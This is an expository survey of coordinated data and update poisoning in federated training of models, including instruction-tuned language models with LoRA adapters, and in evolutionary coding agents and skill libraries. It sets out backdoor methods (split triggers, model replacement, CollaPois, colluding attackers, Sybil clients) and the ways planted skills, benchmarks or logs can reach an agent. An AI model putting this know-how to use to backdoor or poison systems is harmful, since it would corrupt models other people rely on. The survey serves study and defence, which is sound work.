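# Coordinated data poisoning in federated language-model training and evolutionary coding agents

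## How federated training and evolutionary coding agents work, and where poison enters

Federated training trains one model on data that several parties hold and will not share. Each party, or client, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the resulting update to a server, which merges the updates into the shared model. Evolutionary coding agents use a language model to improve software. The model repeatedly rewrites a program, a tool or the agent's own instructions, and the system keeps the versions that pass a selection step, usually based on a test score.

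Federated training and evolutionary coding agents come from different areas of computer science, but both use an automatic rule that accepts material from unvetted people and lets it shape what the system later produces. In data poisoning, an attacker exploits such a rule to corrupt what the system learns from, following its normal procedure without stealing a password or breaking into a machine. In a coordinated attack, several malicious contributors divide or align their contributions to reach a shared goal. Their success depends a good deal on the exact form of the rule.

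### One round of federated training

Federated training began with phones. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, had in mind models that predict the next word on a keyboard or guess which photos a user will look at again. The best training data for such models sits on people's devices, and it includes their passwords and private messages. The algorithm that the team at Google proposed, federated averaging or FedAvg, runs in rounds:

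1. The server picks a random fraction of the clients and sends each of them the current model, $w_t$ (a long list of numbers, the model's parameters).
2. Each chosen client $k$ works through its own $n_k$ examples in small batches, usually several times over. After each batch $b$ it shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the error: $w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla \ell(w; b)$, where $\ell$ measures the error and $\eta$, the learning rate, sets the size of the step.
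3. The client returns its changed model, $w_{t+1}^k$. The examples stay where they are.
4. The server takes a weighted mean of the returned models, and the next round starts from that.

The fourth step is the FedAvg formula:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k$$

Here $S_t$ is the set of clients in the round and $n$ is the total number of examples they hold, so the weights add up to one.

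Suppose three clients hold 100, 300 and 600 examples, and they train a parameter that starts at 2.0 and return values of 5.0, 2.1 and 2.0. The new value, weighted by example count, is 0.1 × 5.0 + 0.3 × 2.1 + 0.6 × 2.0 = 2.33. The smallest client moved the mean by 0.3, and the other two together moved it by 0.03. If the smallest client had returned 50 instead of 5, the new value would have been 6.83. A weighted mean scales down each contribution by a fixed factor but doesn't limit the contribution's size. The factor is not very safe either, because a server that never sees the data cannot count each client's examples, $n_k$.

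Averaging neural networks works better when they start from the same parameters. McMahan and colleagues tested this with pairs of small networks trained to read handwritten digits. The average of two networks performed badly if they had started from different random parameters, but if they had started from the same parameters and then trained on different examples, it did better on the full training set than either one alone. FedAvg meets this condition by restarting every client from the same $w_t$ in each round. Clients can then take many training steps between exchanges, and in McMahan and colleagues' experiments FedAvg needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds than a method in which clients send a single gradient step each time.

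Two features of the original design matter for poisoning. First, the data are non-IID, meaning that one client's examples are not a fair sample of everyone's. One person types far more than another, and in a different language or about different things. An honest client with unusual data sends an unusual update, so a server that rejects unusual updates will reject some honest ones. Second, the averaging step does not require the sender's identity. McMahan and colleagues counted this as an advantage for privacy, because clients could send their updates through an anonymising network, but it also helps saboteurs. They listed corrupted updates from clients among the practical problems they left aside.

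(Some later systems do without the server, and clients pass updates directly to their neighbours.)

### Instruction tuning and LoRA adapters

In federated training of large language models, the clients are more often organisations than phones, and together they usually train only the last stage of a model that somebody else has built. Instruction tuning is further training on pairs of a request and a good answer, which makes the model tend to answer requests instead of merely continuing the text. *ProtegoFed* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which companies collect instruction data from their users, crowdsourcing platforms or third-party datasets, and then tune a model jointly without showing one another the data. Each client's data therefore comes from contributors whom the server never deals with.

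Sending a whole language model back and forth every round would be very expensive. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, found a way to train far fewer numbers. Most of a language model consists of large matrices. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves each original matrix $W_0$ as it is and learns a correction to it, which it writes as the product of two thin matrices:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, where the rank $r$ can be very small. For a 12,288 by 12,288 matrix, the size found in GPT-3, a full correction has about 151 million entries. With $r = 4$, $B$ and $A$ together have 98,304. $B$ starts at zero, so the correction initially does nothing. Hu and colleagues adapted only some of the matrices in GPT-3 this way, which reduced the file they had to store for each task from 350 gigabytes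 to 35 megabytes.

The pair $A$ and $B$ is a LoRA adapter. In federated instruction tuning, as Zhao and colleagues describe it, the server and clients exchange only adapters. The server sends out the shared adapter, each client trains it on its own instructions, and the server applies the FedAvg formula to the adapters the clients return.

There is a mathematical wrinkle in that last step. The model uses the product $BA$, but the server averages $B$ and $A$ separately, and the product of two averages is not the average of the products. With two equally weighted clients,

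$$\frac{B_1 + B_2}{2} \cdot \frac{A_1 + A_2}{2} = \frac{1}{4}\left(B_1A_1 + B_2A_2 + B_1A_2 + B_2A_1\right)$$

whereas the server would have wanted $\frac{1}{2}(B_1A_1 + B_2A_2)$. The last two terms on the right mix one client's $B$ with the other's $A$ and correspond to nothing that anyone trained. In an extreme case, let both matrices be single numbers, 1 and 1 for one client, −1 and −1 for the other. Both clients have learned the correction 1, and the averaged adapter gives 0. *Beyond Parameter Aggregation* (2026) treats this inconsistency as a key challenge of federated LoRA, worst when clients use different configurations, and notes that a method called FLoRA gets round it by stacking the clients' matrices instead of averaging them. A server that wants to screen updates runs into the same thing: two adapters whose entries look nothing alike can make the identical change to the model.

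According to *FedWeave* (2026), clients' instruction data differ in subject, task mix and style, and one client may hold several distinct kinds at once. A hospital and a law firm that tune a model together will probably send different updates, so an update that is far from the others is a weak sign of malice.

### One cycle of an evolutionary coding agent

The best-known evolutionary coding agent is AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind. One standard test problem is to place 26 circles in a unit square, without overlaps, so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The user supplies a seed program that produces a valid arrangement, however poor, and an evaluator, which is code that runs a program and returns a score. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes the cycle that follows.

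1. The system draws a parent program from its archive, the store of earlier programs, along with a few others to serve as inspiration.
2. It builds a prompt from the parent's code, the earlier programs and their scores, and instructions for proposing a change.
3. A language model answers with an edit, and the system applies the edit to the parent to get a child program.
4. The evaluator runs the child and scores it. Here it would check for overlaps and add up the radii.
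5. The archive takes in the child with its score, or the system discards it.

*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) puts the number of repetitions at hundreds to thousands. According to *ThetaEvolve* (2025), AlphaEvolve's archive is a database that ranks programs by measures such as score or diversity and deletes some when it is full.

A search that keeps only its best program tends to get stuck, so AlphaEvolve borrows from two older ideas to keep its programs diverse. One divides the archive into cells by some feature of the program, such as its length, and keeps the best program in each cell. The other splits the population into "islands" that evolve separately and occasionally exchange members. Either way, a program can survive without being the best overall, for example by being the best of the long programs.

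Dong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI*, write the general scheme in a form that can stand next to the FedAvg formula. With $P_t$ for the population at step $t$, $F$ for the evaluator's score, $S$ for the choice of parents, $V$ for variation and $E$ for the choice of survivors,

$$Q_t = V\big(S(P_t; F)\big), \qquad P_{t+1} = E\big(P_t \cup Q_t;\, F\big)$$

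The score $F$ determines which programs have offspring and which survive, so whoever controls the evaluator can influence both. FedAvg dilutes a poisoned update by its weight in the average. The evolutionary formula has no averaging, so a program that passes selection enters whole, and later programs may copy any of its lines.

Even without an attacker, a good score is limited evidence of a program's quality, because the evaluator rewards only what it measures and the program may do much else. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) recorded 121 runs of four such systems, with five language models and 16 tasks. For the programming-contest tasks, they rescored the winning programs on private tests that the search had never used. Two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30% of their rescored problems. On one problem, ShinkaEvolve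 improved its public score but lost 1,610 rating points on the private tests, while OpenEvolve gained 1,606 on those tests.

In the same runs, about 30% of the lines that the systems added during a search were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier in that search. Pelleriti and colleagues were studying wasted effort, and nobody had planted malicious code. Still, I would not expect an unwanted line to stay gone after it drops out of the current best program, since it could come back from an older program in the archive, or the language model could tend to write it again.

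Some pipelines therefore add a second check. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* describes a pipeline in which another agent reviews each scored program before it can enter the database and rejects those that exploit the scoring function.

### Program search, self-rewriting agents and skill libraries

AlphaEvolve and its open-source counterpart OpenEvolve search for a better program for a task the user has set, while the searching system itself stays the same. The user typically supplies the evaluator, as *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) notes, and also the seed. For example, in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve an existing detector of harmful requests as its seed and a weighted error rate to reduce.

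Outsiders have little opportunity to poison a search that one careful user starts from one seed program, but they have more when people reuse each other's results. Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) start *TurboEvolve* searches from pools of programs, which may come from earlier runs or external sources, and have published one such pool for others to use.

Other agents rewrite their own code. The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) starts from one simple coding agent with two tools. The agent's tools, prompts and order of work evolve, but the underlying language model never changes. In each cycle, a parent agent reads the logs of its own benchmark run, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code, and the system tests the resulting child on the benchmark. After 80 cycles, the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, had risen from 20% to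 50%.

A child joins the archive as long as it runs and can still edit a codebase. Its score affects only how often it becomes a parent, and Zhang and colleagues gave every agent in the archive some chance of being selected, to preserve odd ideas that might prove useful later. This would also protect a planted habit that lowers an agent's score by a few points. The procedure for proposing improvements is fixed in this design, whereas *Hyperagents* (2026) allows it to be modified too.

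Other agents accumulate skills, which are reusable pieces of know-how. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (2026) defines a skill as a root document of instructions, a set of auxiliary resources such as scripts and templates, and conditions that govern when to use it. The idea goes back to *Voyager* (2023), whose agent plays the computer game Minecraft. The agent sets itself a task, then writes code and tries it in the game for at most four rounds. If a second model, the critic, judges that the task is done, the code goes into the skill library, and the agent can retrieve it for later tasks.

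That loop doesn't rank skills against one another or breed new ones from a scored population, so Voyager, like many agents of this type, is not strictly evolutionary. These agents belong with the others because they store code they wrote and run it again later, so a bad contribution can outlast the task that produced it. It can also outlast the agent. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) recounts that a different agent solved tasks with Voyager's library that it could not solve without it. The critic matters just as much, since Voyager discovered 73% fewer items without it.

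Skills have since become ordinary files. *How Agent Skills Evolve* (2026), a study of skills on GitHub, describes the usual form as a folder with a guidance file named SKILL.md and sometimes scripts or reference documents. According to *EvoSkill* (2026), people still write most skills by hand, and agents load short descriptions at startup, then the instructions when a task calls for them. The scripts run without their text entering the model's context, which saves space but also means that an agent can execute code the language model has not read.

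A skill planted in an agent's library takes effect only if the agent picks it. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), a survey, reports that performance declines sharply once a single agent's library passes roughly 64 to 128 skills, as the right skill gets harder to find among the distractors. Planted skills get harder to find too. Agents also write new skills, influenced by what they have just read. *EVOMAL* (2026) points out that an agent may reproduce a pattern from someone else's code in a skill of its own, which it then stores and reads again.

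### Terms for the attacks

Suppose several cookery websites jointly tune a recipe assistant. A visitor to one of them submits a few hundred questions and answers in which every dish, even pancakes, is garnished with parsley. The website trains on them in good faith, and the assistant starts to favor parsley in its recipes. This is data poisoning, in which the training procedure works as intended but the data is bad.

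Suppose the operator of one website trains its adapter honestly but multiplies the resulting change by ten before sending it, so that its house style outweighs the others. This is update poisoning, which many papers call model poisoning. Only a malicious client can do this, because visitors to the website can't access the update. A malicious client can also poison its training data.

A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. For example, the assistant might give normal recipes but end its answer with a line of verse whenever a request contains the trigger word "marigold". The attacker wants the assistant to behave normally on all other requests so that tests without the trigger won't reveal the backdoor.

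The attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the attacker's intended behaviour appears. If testers send 200 requests containing "marigold" and 170 answers end in verse, the rate is 85%. In one experiment, Zhao and colleagues divided a set of questions and answers evenly among ten clients and poisoned a tenth of each client's examples. The clients were honest, and the attackers were users and other suppliers of data. The researchers set the share of poisoned examples but did not specify how many attackers there were or whether they coordinated. With no defence, the attack success rate was between 91% and almost 100%, depending on the kind of trigger and on which language model the clients were tuning, Llama or Vicuna. In a related test, the backdoor began to show when only about 2% of the examples were poisoned.

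These terms apply to evolutionary coding agents with some adjustment. A benchmark whose hidden tests accept only British spelling in variable names could lead a self-rewriting agent to add "always write *colour*" to its own instructions. This is data poisoning without a trigger, because the habit appears in ordinary work. The success rate is then the share of ordinary tasks that show the habit, which is not comparable to the success rate of a triggered backdoor. The closest equivalent to update poisoning is supplying a finished program or skill that already contains the unwanted part.

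Persistence, how long planted behaviour lasts after the attacker stops contributing, also differs between the two settings. In federated training, later honest rounds keep changing the parameters and may gradually remove the behaviour. In an evolutionary coding agent, an archive or skill library keeps an entry until something removes it. Dong and colleagues treat this inheritance, in which later versions build on accepted changes, as the defining feature of a self-evolving system.

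### Entry points

An attacker needs write access to only one of the sources a system draws on. For example, Roesner and Kohno (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, consider an attacker who controls only the benchmark and cannot alter the agent or its language model. The attacker could publish a new set of tasks and wait for a developer to use it, or circulate a doctored copy of a well-known benchmark.

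Poison is least conspicuous when it enters through recorded experience. *MUSE-Autoskill* (2026) gives each skill a memory file, where the agent adds notes and lessons as it works. OpenEvolve can copy error messages and build warnings from one program's run into the prompt for the next. If an outsider managed to get text into a log, that text could reach the language model without ever being a candidate for selection.

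Systems differ greatly in how strictly they screen new entries. OpenEvolve lets users replace the rule for accepting new programs, except that the initial seed cannot be rejected. ASPIRE, a robotics system described in *When the World Is the Test Suite*, is at the strict end. Its many agents share one library, and a repair enters it only after a fresh verifier agent has reproduced the repair's success on the original task.

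| Entry point | Who can write to it | Which rule admits the contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Client data | The client, and anyone who supplies it with text: users, crowd workers, publishers of datasets | The client's own collection and cleaning; the server never sees the text |
| Client updates | Any party enrolled as a client | In FedAvg, every update from a selected client enters the weighted mean; robust aggregation replaces this with a rule that limits a malicious minority |
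| Peer messages | Neighbouring clients, in training without a server | Each client's own rule for mixing its neighbours' models with its own |
| Benchmarks | Whoever writes, publishes or redistributes the tasks and the scoring code | The developer's decision to use them; after that, the benchmark helps decide what else gets in |
| Seed programs | The user, and the authors of earlier runs or external pools | The initial seed enters OpenEvolve automatically; pooled seeds in TurboEvolve pass the same feasibility checks as evolved programs |
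| Skills | The agent, its users, and authors who publish on skill platforms | A critic or verifier for skills the agent writes; for downloaded skills, often just the decision to install them |
| Recorded experience | The agent, and indirectly anyone whose text or code ends up in its notes and logs | The agent's own choice to write a note, or automatic logging; often no test at all |

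## What several attackers gain over one

A lone malicious client has little influence under FedAvg. The server selects it only occasionally and averages its update with those of honest clients, whose updates in later rounds weaken the backdoor. To gain influence, the attacker can strengthen each poisoned update or control more clients. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) compared these approaches in a word-prediction task with 80,000 participants. Reaching a 50% success rate took 400 malicious clients with ordinary data poisoning, but 8 with model replacement, a form of update poisoning in which the attacker enlarges its update until it outweighs the honest ones.

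Several attackers can also divide the work. In the best-known scheme, the distributed backdoor attack, each malicious client trains on one piece of a trigger. Experiments published in November 2026 indicate that most of the scheme's benefit came from the extra attackers, though many researchers have believed that splitting the trigger makes a backdoor stronger, longer-lasting and harder to detect.

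### One trigger in four pieces

*DBA* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2020) introduced the distributed backdoor attack. Its trigger for images was four short bars. In an ordinary backdoor attack, a malicious client adds all four bars to some of its training pictures and labels those pictures with the class it wants the model to predict. In the distributed version, four malicious clients add one bar each. No client trains on the complete trigger, but the attackers use it on the finished model. They agree on the pieces beforehand and don't need to communicate after that.

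The image experiments had four attackers among 100 clients, and an experiment on loan records had three among 51. When the attackers sent poisoned updates in every round, the split trigger always had a higher success rate than the whole trigger. When each attacker poisoned the model only once, the split trigger still worked 89% of the time 50 rounds later on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, while a single attacker's whole trigger worked 21% of the time. The split attack also did better against two robust aggregation rules.

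The second test shows what is wrong with the comparison. The server updated the shared model $G$ by

$$G_{t+1} = G_t + \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(L_i - G_t\right)$$

where $L_i$ is the model that client $i$ returned, $n$ was 10 and the server's learning rate $\eta$ was 0.1. Each client's change therefore counted for a hundredth of its size. The attackers multiplied their changes by 100, which cancelled this exactly, so every poisoned update reached the shared model at full strength. On MNIST, the four attackers did this in rounds 12, 14, 16 and 18, and the single attacker did it once, in round 18. Xie and colleagues had made sure that both sides trained on about the same number of trigger pixels, but four full-strength updates were competing with one.

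### The attacker's budget

Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed nineteen studies of coordinated backdoors. None of them compared a split trigger with a whole trigger used by the same attackers. To say what a fair comparison would have to hold fixed, they defined an attacker budget with five parts:

$$\mathcal{B} = (|\mathcal{M}|,\ U,\ P,\ \Omega,\ Q)$$

$|\mathcal{M}|$ is the number of malicious clients, $U$ the number of malicious updates they submit, $P$ the number of poisoned examples used to produce those updates, $\Omega$ the total weight of those updates in the server's averages, and $Q$ the total number of trigger pixels in the poisoned examples.

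No comparison can match all five. If four attackers poison the same pictures but each adds only one bar of the trigger instead of all four, $U$, $P$ and $\Omega$ stay the same but $Q$ falls to a quarter. To match $Q$, the attackers with the whole trigger would have to poison a quarter as many pictures, and then $P$ would differ. Lian and colleagues ran both comparisons.

The number of malicious clients matters because of how the server draws its participants. Suppose it draws 10 of 100 clients in each round. One attacker then appears in 10% of rounds. With four attackers, the chance that the server draws none of them is

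$$\frac{90 \times 89 \times 88 \times 87}{100 \times 99 \times 98 \times 97} \approx 0.652$$

so at least one of the four appears in about 35% of rounds. Over 200 rounds, that is about 70 rounds with an attacker instead of 20. The expected number of malicious updates rises from 20 to 80, since two attackers sometimes turn up together.

The four attackers seldom appear in the same round. Exactly one appears in 30% of rounds, two or more in about 5%, and all four in about one round in 18,700. The pieces of a split trigger are therefore almost never all averaged together in one round, and have to accumulate in the model over many rounds. In the test with poisoning in every round, Xie and colleagues avoided this problem by placing all the attackers in every round.

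With few attackers, most rounds include none of them, and the model can forget the backdoor between the rounds that do. *Multi-Target Federated Backdoor Attack Based on Feature Aggregation* (Hao, Hao and colleagues, 2025) describes this risk even when the attackers poison continuously. An attacker would need to control seven of the 100 clients for at least one of them to be present in more than half the rounds.

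### The 875-run comparison

Lian and colleagues tested image classifiers ranging from small networks for digits and clothing to two larger networks, ResNet-18 and VGG-11, on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of animals and vehicles). The server drew 10 of 100 clients per round and averaged their updates with equal weights. The malicious clients did not enlarge their updates. They could take part for 200 rounds, which were followed by 100 rounds with only honest clients. The main experiment compared three set-ups: one attacker with the whole trigger, four attackers each with the whole trigger, and four attackers with one piece each. A fourth set-up gave each of four attackers two pieces, so that any three together held the complete trigger.

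Everything else was the same in each comparison, including the clients, their data and the order in which the server drew them. The researchers repeated each configuration five times with different random starting values. This is how often the complete trigger worked on ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10:

| Attackers and trigger | At the end of the attack | After 100 honest rounds |
|---|---|---|
| One attacker, whole trigger | 51.5% | 17.2% |
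| Four attackers, whole trigger | 87.0% | 53.2% |
| Four attackers, one piece each | 86.4% | 43.6% |
| Four attackers, two pieces each | 88.4% | 56.6% |

Going from one attacker to four added about 36 points at both times. Splitting the trigger among the four made almost no difference at first and subtracted about 10 points later.

Using more attackers raised the success rate in every repetition of every configuration in which the researchers measured the effect. The average gain ranged from 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points. The smallest gain was in an easy case where one attacker already succeeded about 92% of the time, and the largest came from using 14 attackers instead of one. Splitting the trigger among the same attackers changed the success rate by −16.5 to +18.5 points when the attacks with and without a split trigger were equally free to tune their training.

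That condition excludes some much worse results for the split trigger, which trailed the whole trigger by up to 56 points on small networks trained to recognize digits and clothing. In those runs, the attackers trained for two passes over their local data, a number the researchers chose because it was enough for the whole trigger. At that setting, the networks often failed to learn the split trigger at all. When both kinds of attack could use up to six passes, the split trigger did as well as the whole one or slightly better.

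Lian and colleagues also repeated the single-shot test from *DBA* on CIFAR-10, with enlarged updates in rounds 1, 3, 5 and 7. After 100 honest rounds, four attackers who each used a piece of the trigger kept a success rate 8.5 points higher than one attacker who had poisoned once, so the original advantage was real. But four attackers who each used the whole trigger kept a success rate 22.8 points higher than that one attacker. A single attacker who poisoned four times came within 6.1 points of those four, so the advantage came from poisoning four times, regardless of how many attackers did it.

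The researchers also ran the attack with all four attackers in every round for 20 rounds, which gives the same expected 80 malicious updates as the 200-round version. On ResNet-18, the whole trigger reached 92% in the short attack and 87% in the long one. After 100 honest rounds, those figures had fallen to 32% and 53%. An experiment that forces attackers into every round and stops measuring when they leave will probably overstate the danger from a short campaign.

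### Where the pieces sit

The four bars in *DBA* are only a few pixels apart. When Lian and colleagues moved them to the corners of the picture, the split trigger did better than the whole one. On ResNet-18 after 100 honest rounds, splitting lowered the success rate by 9.6 points with the bars close together, but raised it by 3.8 with the bars eight pixels apart and by 16.6 with the bars in the corners. Moving the bars from close together to the corners added 28.5 points to the split trigger's success rate and only 2.3 to the whole trigger's. Splitting also helped in the corner layout on VGG-11, on CIFAR-10 in black and white, and on a set of traffic signs, although there the gain was at most 2.6 points.

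The researchers added these runs after they knew the main results, and they treat them as exploratory. Moving the bars to the corners changes both the distance between them and their position in the picture, so the cause is uncertain. On two small networks, the split trigger was about 63 points behind in the corners too at the end of the attack, and the researchers did not repeat those runs with more local training.

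By contrast, *ADCA* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that placing the pieces in the four corners significantly lowered the success rate. The paper suggests that a convolutional network looks at small areas of a picture and cannot combine features that far apart. The models also learned from unlabelled pictures by comparing altered copies of the same image. These copies are usually cropped at random, which may cut off a piece in a corner. Whether splitting helps seems to depend on the combination of layout, model and training method, and the effect of each is not well understood.

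### Pieces that work alone

Lian and colleagues tested every combination of trigger pieces and found that none of 60 models from the distributed attack needed all four, although the attack is supposed to plant a trigger that works only when complete. In 19 of those models, a single piece worked at least 80% of the time. The best single piece worked a median 86% as often as the complete trigger in models trained on pieces, compared with 19% in models trained on the whole trigger.

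The split attack planted several triggers, each of which nearly worked by itself. The researchers looked at fifteen published attack and defence papers that use *DBA* as a test case, and all fifteen measured only the complete trigger. A defence could pass such a test and still leave part of the trigger working.

To see whether this happens, they repaired CIFAR-10 models after the attack, using 100 clean pictures held by the server. Retraining the network left the backdoors in place, and so did removing its little-used parts before retraining. A third method, Neural Cleanse, uses the model to find a pattern that acts as a trigger, then trains the model to ignore it. This suppressed the single pieces along with the complete trigger, and no model still responded to a piece after it had stopped responding to the complete trigger.

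The layout again made a difference, though. With the bars close together on ResNet-18, Neural Cleanse cut the split trigger's success rate from 86.4% to 11.7%, and the whole trigger's from 87.0% to 20.9%. With the bars in the corners, the split trigger's rate fell from 92.7% to 58.4%, and the whole trigger's from 85.7% to 35.4%. The split trigger's lead in that layout grew from 7 points to 23, and it was ahead in all five repetitions. Across the models, the repair lowered accuracy on clean pictures by 5.6 to 9.6 points. The researchers tried only one configuration of each repair method, and do not know why the repair was less effective against the corner pieces.

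Splitting the trigger did not help the attackers get past filters that inspect updates before the server combines them. On the digit and clothing tasks, three of these filters kept the success rate of every four-attacker version below 3%. On ResNet-18, the success rate was 9.4% to 27.7% with the whole trigger and 3.0% to 8.8% with the split trigger, and the filters accepted the split attackers' updates no more often than those carrying the whole trigger. These results contradict the belief that smaller pieces make an update look less suspicious, at least when the trigger's bars are in their usual position.

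### Four problems for a group of attackers

A group of attackers faces problems that are milder or absent for a lone attacker. Lian and colleagues sort these problems into coverage, detectability, retention and interference.

Coverage fails when a piece never reaches the model because the server does not draw its holder or the holder drops out. In a campaign of 200 rounds with 10 of 100 clients per round, the server is almost certain to draw each attacker at least once. In a campaign of 20 rounds, the chance that it misses at least one of four attackers is about 40%. Giving each piece to more than one attacker reduces this risk. It also helped in the long campaign, as the table above shows. On ResNet-18, the success rate after 100 honest rounds was 13 points higher when attackers had two pieces each than when they had one, although each poisoned picture carried only half of the whole trigger.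 Another scheme uses 14 attackers, one for each possible incomplete combination of the four pieces. In Lian and colleagues' test, this beat giving all 14 attackers the whole trigger by 0.2 to 9.1 points, whereas using 14 attackers instead of one added 48.7 to 83.4 points.

Detectability is the risk that a single malicious update looks abnormal. A group can spread an abnormal change over several updates to evade filters that inspect updates one by one, for example by shrinking each update while keeping their sum the same. Splitting a trigger is a separate technique and does not by itself spread the change in this way.

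Retention means that the backdoor keeps working after the attackers leave. Published figures vary widely. The scheme with 14 attackers kept 99.5% success on digits, 79.5% on CIFAR-10 and 57.8% on traffic signs after 120 rounds without attackers. But twelve of the nineteen studies did not report any period without attackers, so their high success rates show only that a backdoor works while attackers keep renewing it. None of the other seven compared its method on equal terms with the best single-attacker methods.

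Interference arises when several backdoors, each with its own trigger and intended output, compete for capacity in the same model. Hao and colleagues tried to plant a backdoor for every class at once. Their malicious clients behaved honestly until the shared model was nearly finished. Each then trained a faint, image-sized trigger for every class, and a coordinator among the attackers averaged these triggers much as a FedAvg server averages models. The experiments used ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and varied the malicious share from 1% to 50% of 100 clients. The trigger for one class came close to 95% success, while the success of the others depended to varying degrees on the number of attackers. Measuring interference properly would require a comparison in which the same attackers plant a single backdoor, but studies rarely include one.

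### Collusion without a split trigger

The weak results for splitting do not mean that coordination is useless. In CollaPois, an attack from Lai, Khalil and colleagues (2025), in *A Client-level Assessment of Collaborative Backdoor Poisoning in Non-IID Federated Learning*, the attackers divide nothing. They pool their data and train one complete backdoored model, $X$, before they begin. Whenever the server draws one of them, that client ignores its own data and returns the change

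$$\Delta = \psi\,(X - \theta_t)$$

where $\theta_t$ is the current shared model and $\psi$ is a random number between 0.9 and 1. If the client were alone, this would move the shared model at least 90% of the way to $X$. The random factor makes the updates differ slightly, so that the server cannot easily work out $X$ or recognise a pattern. This is update poisoning.

The attack depends on honest clients having different data, which makes their updates point in different directions and partly cancel out in the average. The attackers' updates all point towards $X$ and add up. Lai and colleagues tested this with 3,400 clients on handwritten characters and 5,600 clients on short texts classified by sentiment. They made at most 1% of clients malicious, and the server drew each client with 1% probability in each round. With 56 attackers among the 5,600 clients, about 43% of rounds would include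 at least one attacker.

With 1% of clients malicious, CollaPois had a success rate on the sentiment task about 26% higher than the best of three older attacks, one of which was the distributed backdoor attack. All four attacks had the same share of malicious clients, so the number of attackers cannot explain the difference. CollaPois's backdoor also lasted well on the character task, where its success rate dropped 1% over 40 rounds, compared with 40% for model replacement.

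To explain why so few attackers suffice, Lai and colleagues derive a minimum share for a worst case in which all honest updates pull against the attackers:

$$\frac{|\mathcal{C}|}{|N|} \ge \frac{2 - \sigma^2 - \mu^2}{a + b + 2 - \sigma^2 - \mu^2}$$

Here $|\mathcal{C}|$ is the number of malicious clients, $|N|$ is the number of all clients, $a$ and $b$ are the limits of $\psi$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and spread, in radians, of the angle at which honest updates pull. A wider angle means weaker opposition. With $\psi$ between 0.9 and 1 and no spread, the minimum is 32% at 60 degrees and 2.6% at 80 degrees. The 2.6% is too low because the derivation replaces the cosine of the angle with the first two terms of its series, which is a poor approximation near a right angle. The exact cosine gives about 15%. Scattered honest updates do help the attackers, as the formula implies, but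 the evidence that 1% can be enough comes from the experiments.

With only 0.5% of clients malicious, Lai and colleagues report that a backdoor worked 86% of the time on average among the most affected quarter of honest clients. They picked that quarter by a score that includes the success rate itself, which partly accounts for the high figure. The success rate also varied between clients, which a single average would hide. In one test on characters, the backdoor worked 98% of the time for the most affected 1% of clients and 32% of the time for the least affected half. The clients whose data most resembled the attackers' data were the most affected.

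In ADCA, the attackers split the trigger among themselves and cooperate throughout training. Normally every client begins a round from the server's model, in which honest updates have already diluted the backdoor. The attackers instead merge their own models after each round, giving more weight to those whose features closely match the others', and begin the next round from the merged model. They must therefore communicate privately in every round, whereas attackers in the original distributed attack need to agree only once, in advance.

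Wang and colleagues tested ADCA on image encoders, which turn pictures into features for a later classifier. Five of 25 clients were malicious and the server drew ten per round, so about 94% of rounds would include at least one attacker. ADCA's success rate ranged from 85.6% to 96.6% across six pairs of datasets. A version in which the colluders used plain averaging reached 61.7% to 70.9%. One defence designed for this kind of training reduced ADCA's success rate to between 45% and 51%, and four others left it above 85%.

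It is hard to tell how much of this is due to the merging and how much to the split trigger. Removing one lowered the success rate from 96% to 70% and removing the other lowered it to 87%, but the text and the table in *ADCA* disagree about which was which. Among the older attacks tested, the plain distributed attack did slightly worse than BadEncoder, which uses the whole trigger, in all six pairs of datasets. That agrees with Lian and colleagues' finding that splitting the trigger in the usual layout brings no gain.

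### Fake clients

One person can act as several attackers by enrolling many fake clients, known as Sybil clients, or by taking over a fleet of devices. Because that person runs all the malicious clients, they can easily coordinate them by assigning pieces, sharing a backdoored model or merging models between rounds.

Fake clients are useful mainly because the server draws participants by identity. In the repeat of the *DBA* test, one attacker who poisoned four times did nearly as well as four attackers. A single client cannot choose to take part four times as often when the server draws at random, but enrolling three more identities has almost the same effect. A check on who may enrol therefore limits how often an attacker can poison, whatever kind of backdoor they intend. The check is far easier to apply to ten banks that sign a contract than to an app open to any phone, and it does not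 stop an attacker who takes over a genuine client.

FoolsGold, one of the two rules that Xie and colleagues tested, looks for Sybil clients by comparing clients' histories and flags those that keep pushing the model the same way as one another. Attackers that each use a different piece of a trigger might look less alike than attackers that use the same trigger. The tests against FoolsGold cannot settle this, because they used more malicious clients for the split attack than for the single-attacker one.

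### From images to text

This evidence comes almost entirely from image models. All 875 runs used image classifiers with small visible patches as triggers, and ADCA and the attack by Hao and colleagues were also tested on images. CollaPois did include a text model, but it was a small classifier for short posts. None of these experiments tuned a large language model to follow instructions.

The sampling arithmetic is the same for language models, because it depends only on the number of clients and how the server draws them. But many groups that tune a language model will be small. If ten companies all take part in every round, one malicious company can poison every round and accounts for a tenth of each equally weighted average. A second attacker adds weight and poisoned examples but doesn't increase the number of rounds that include an attacker.

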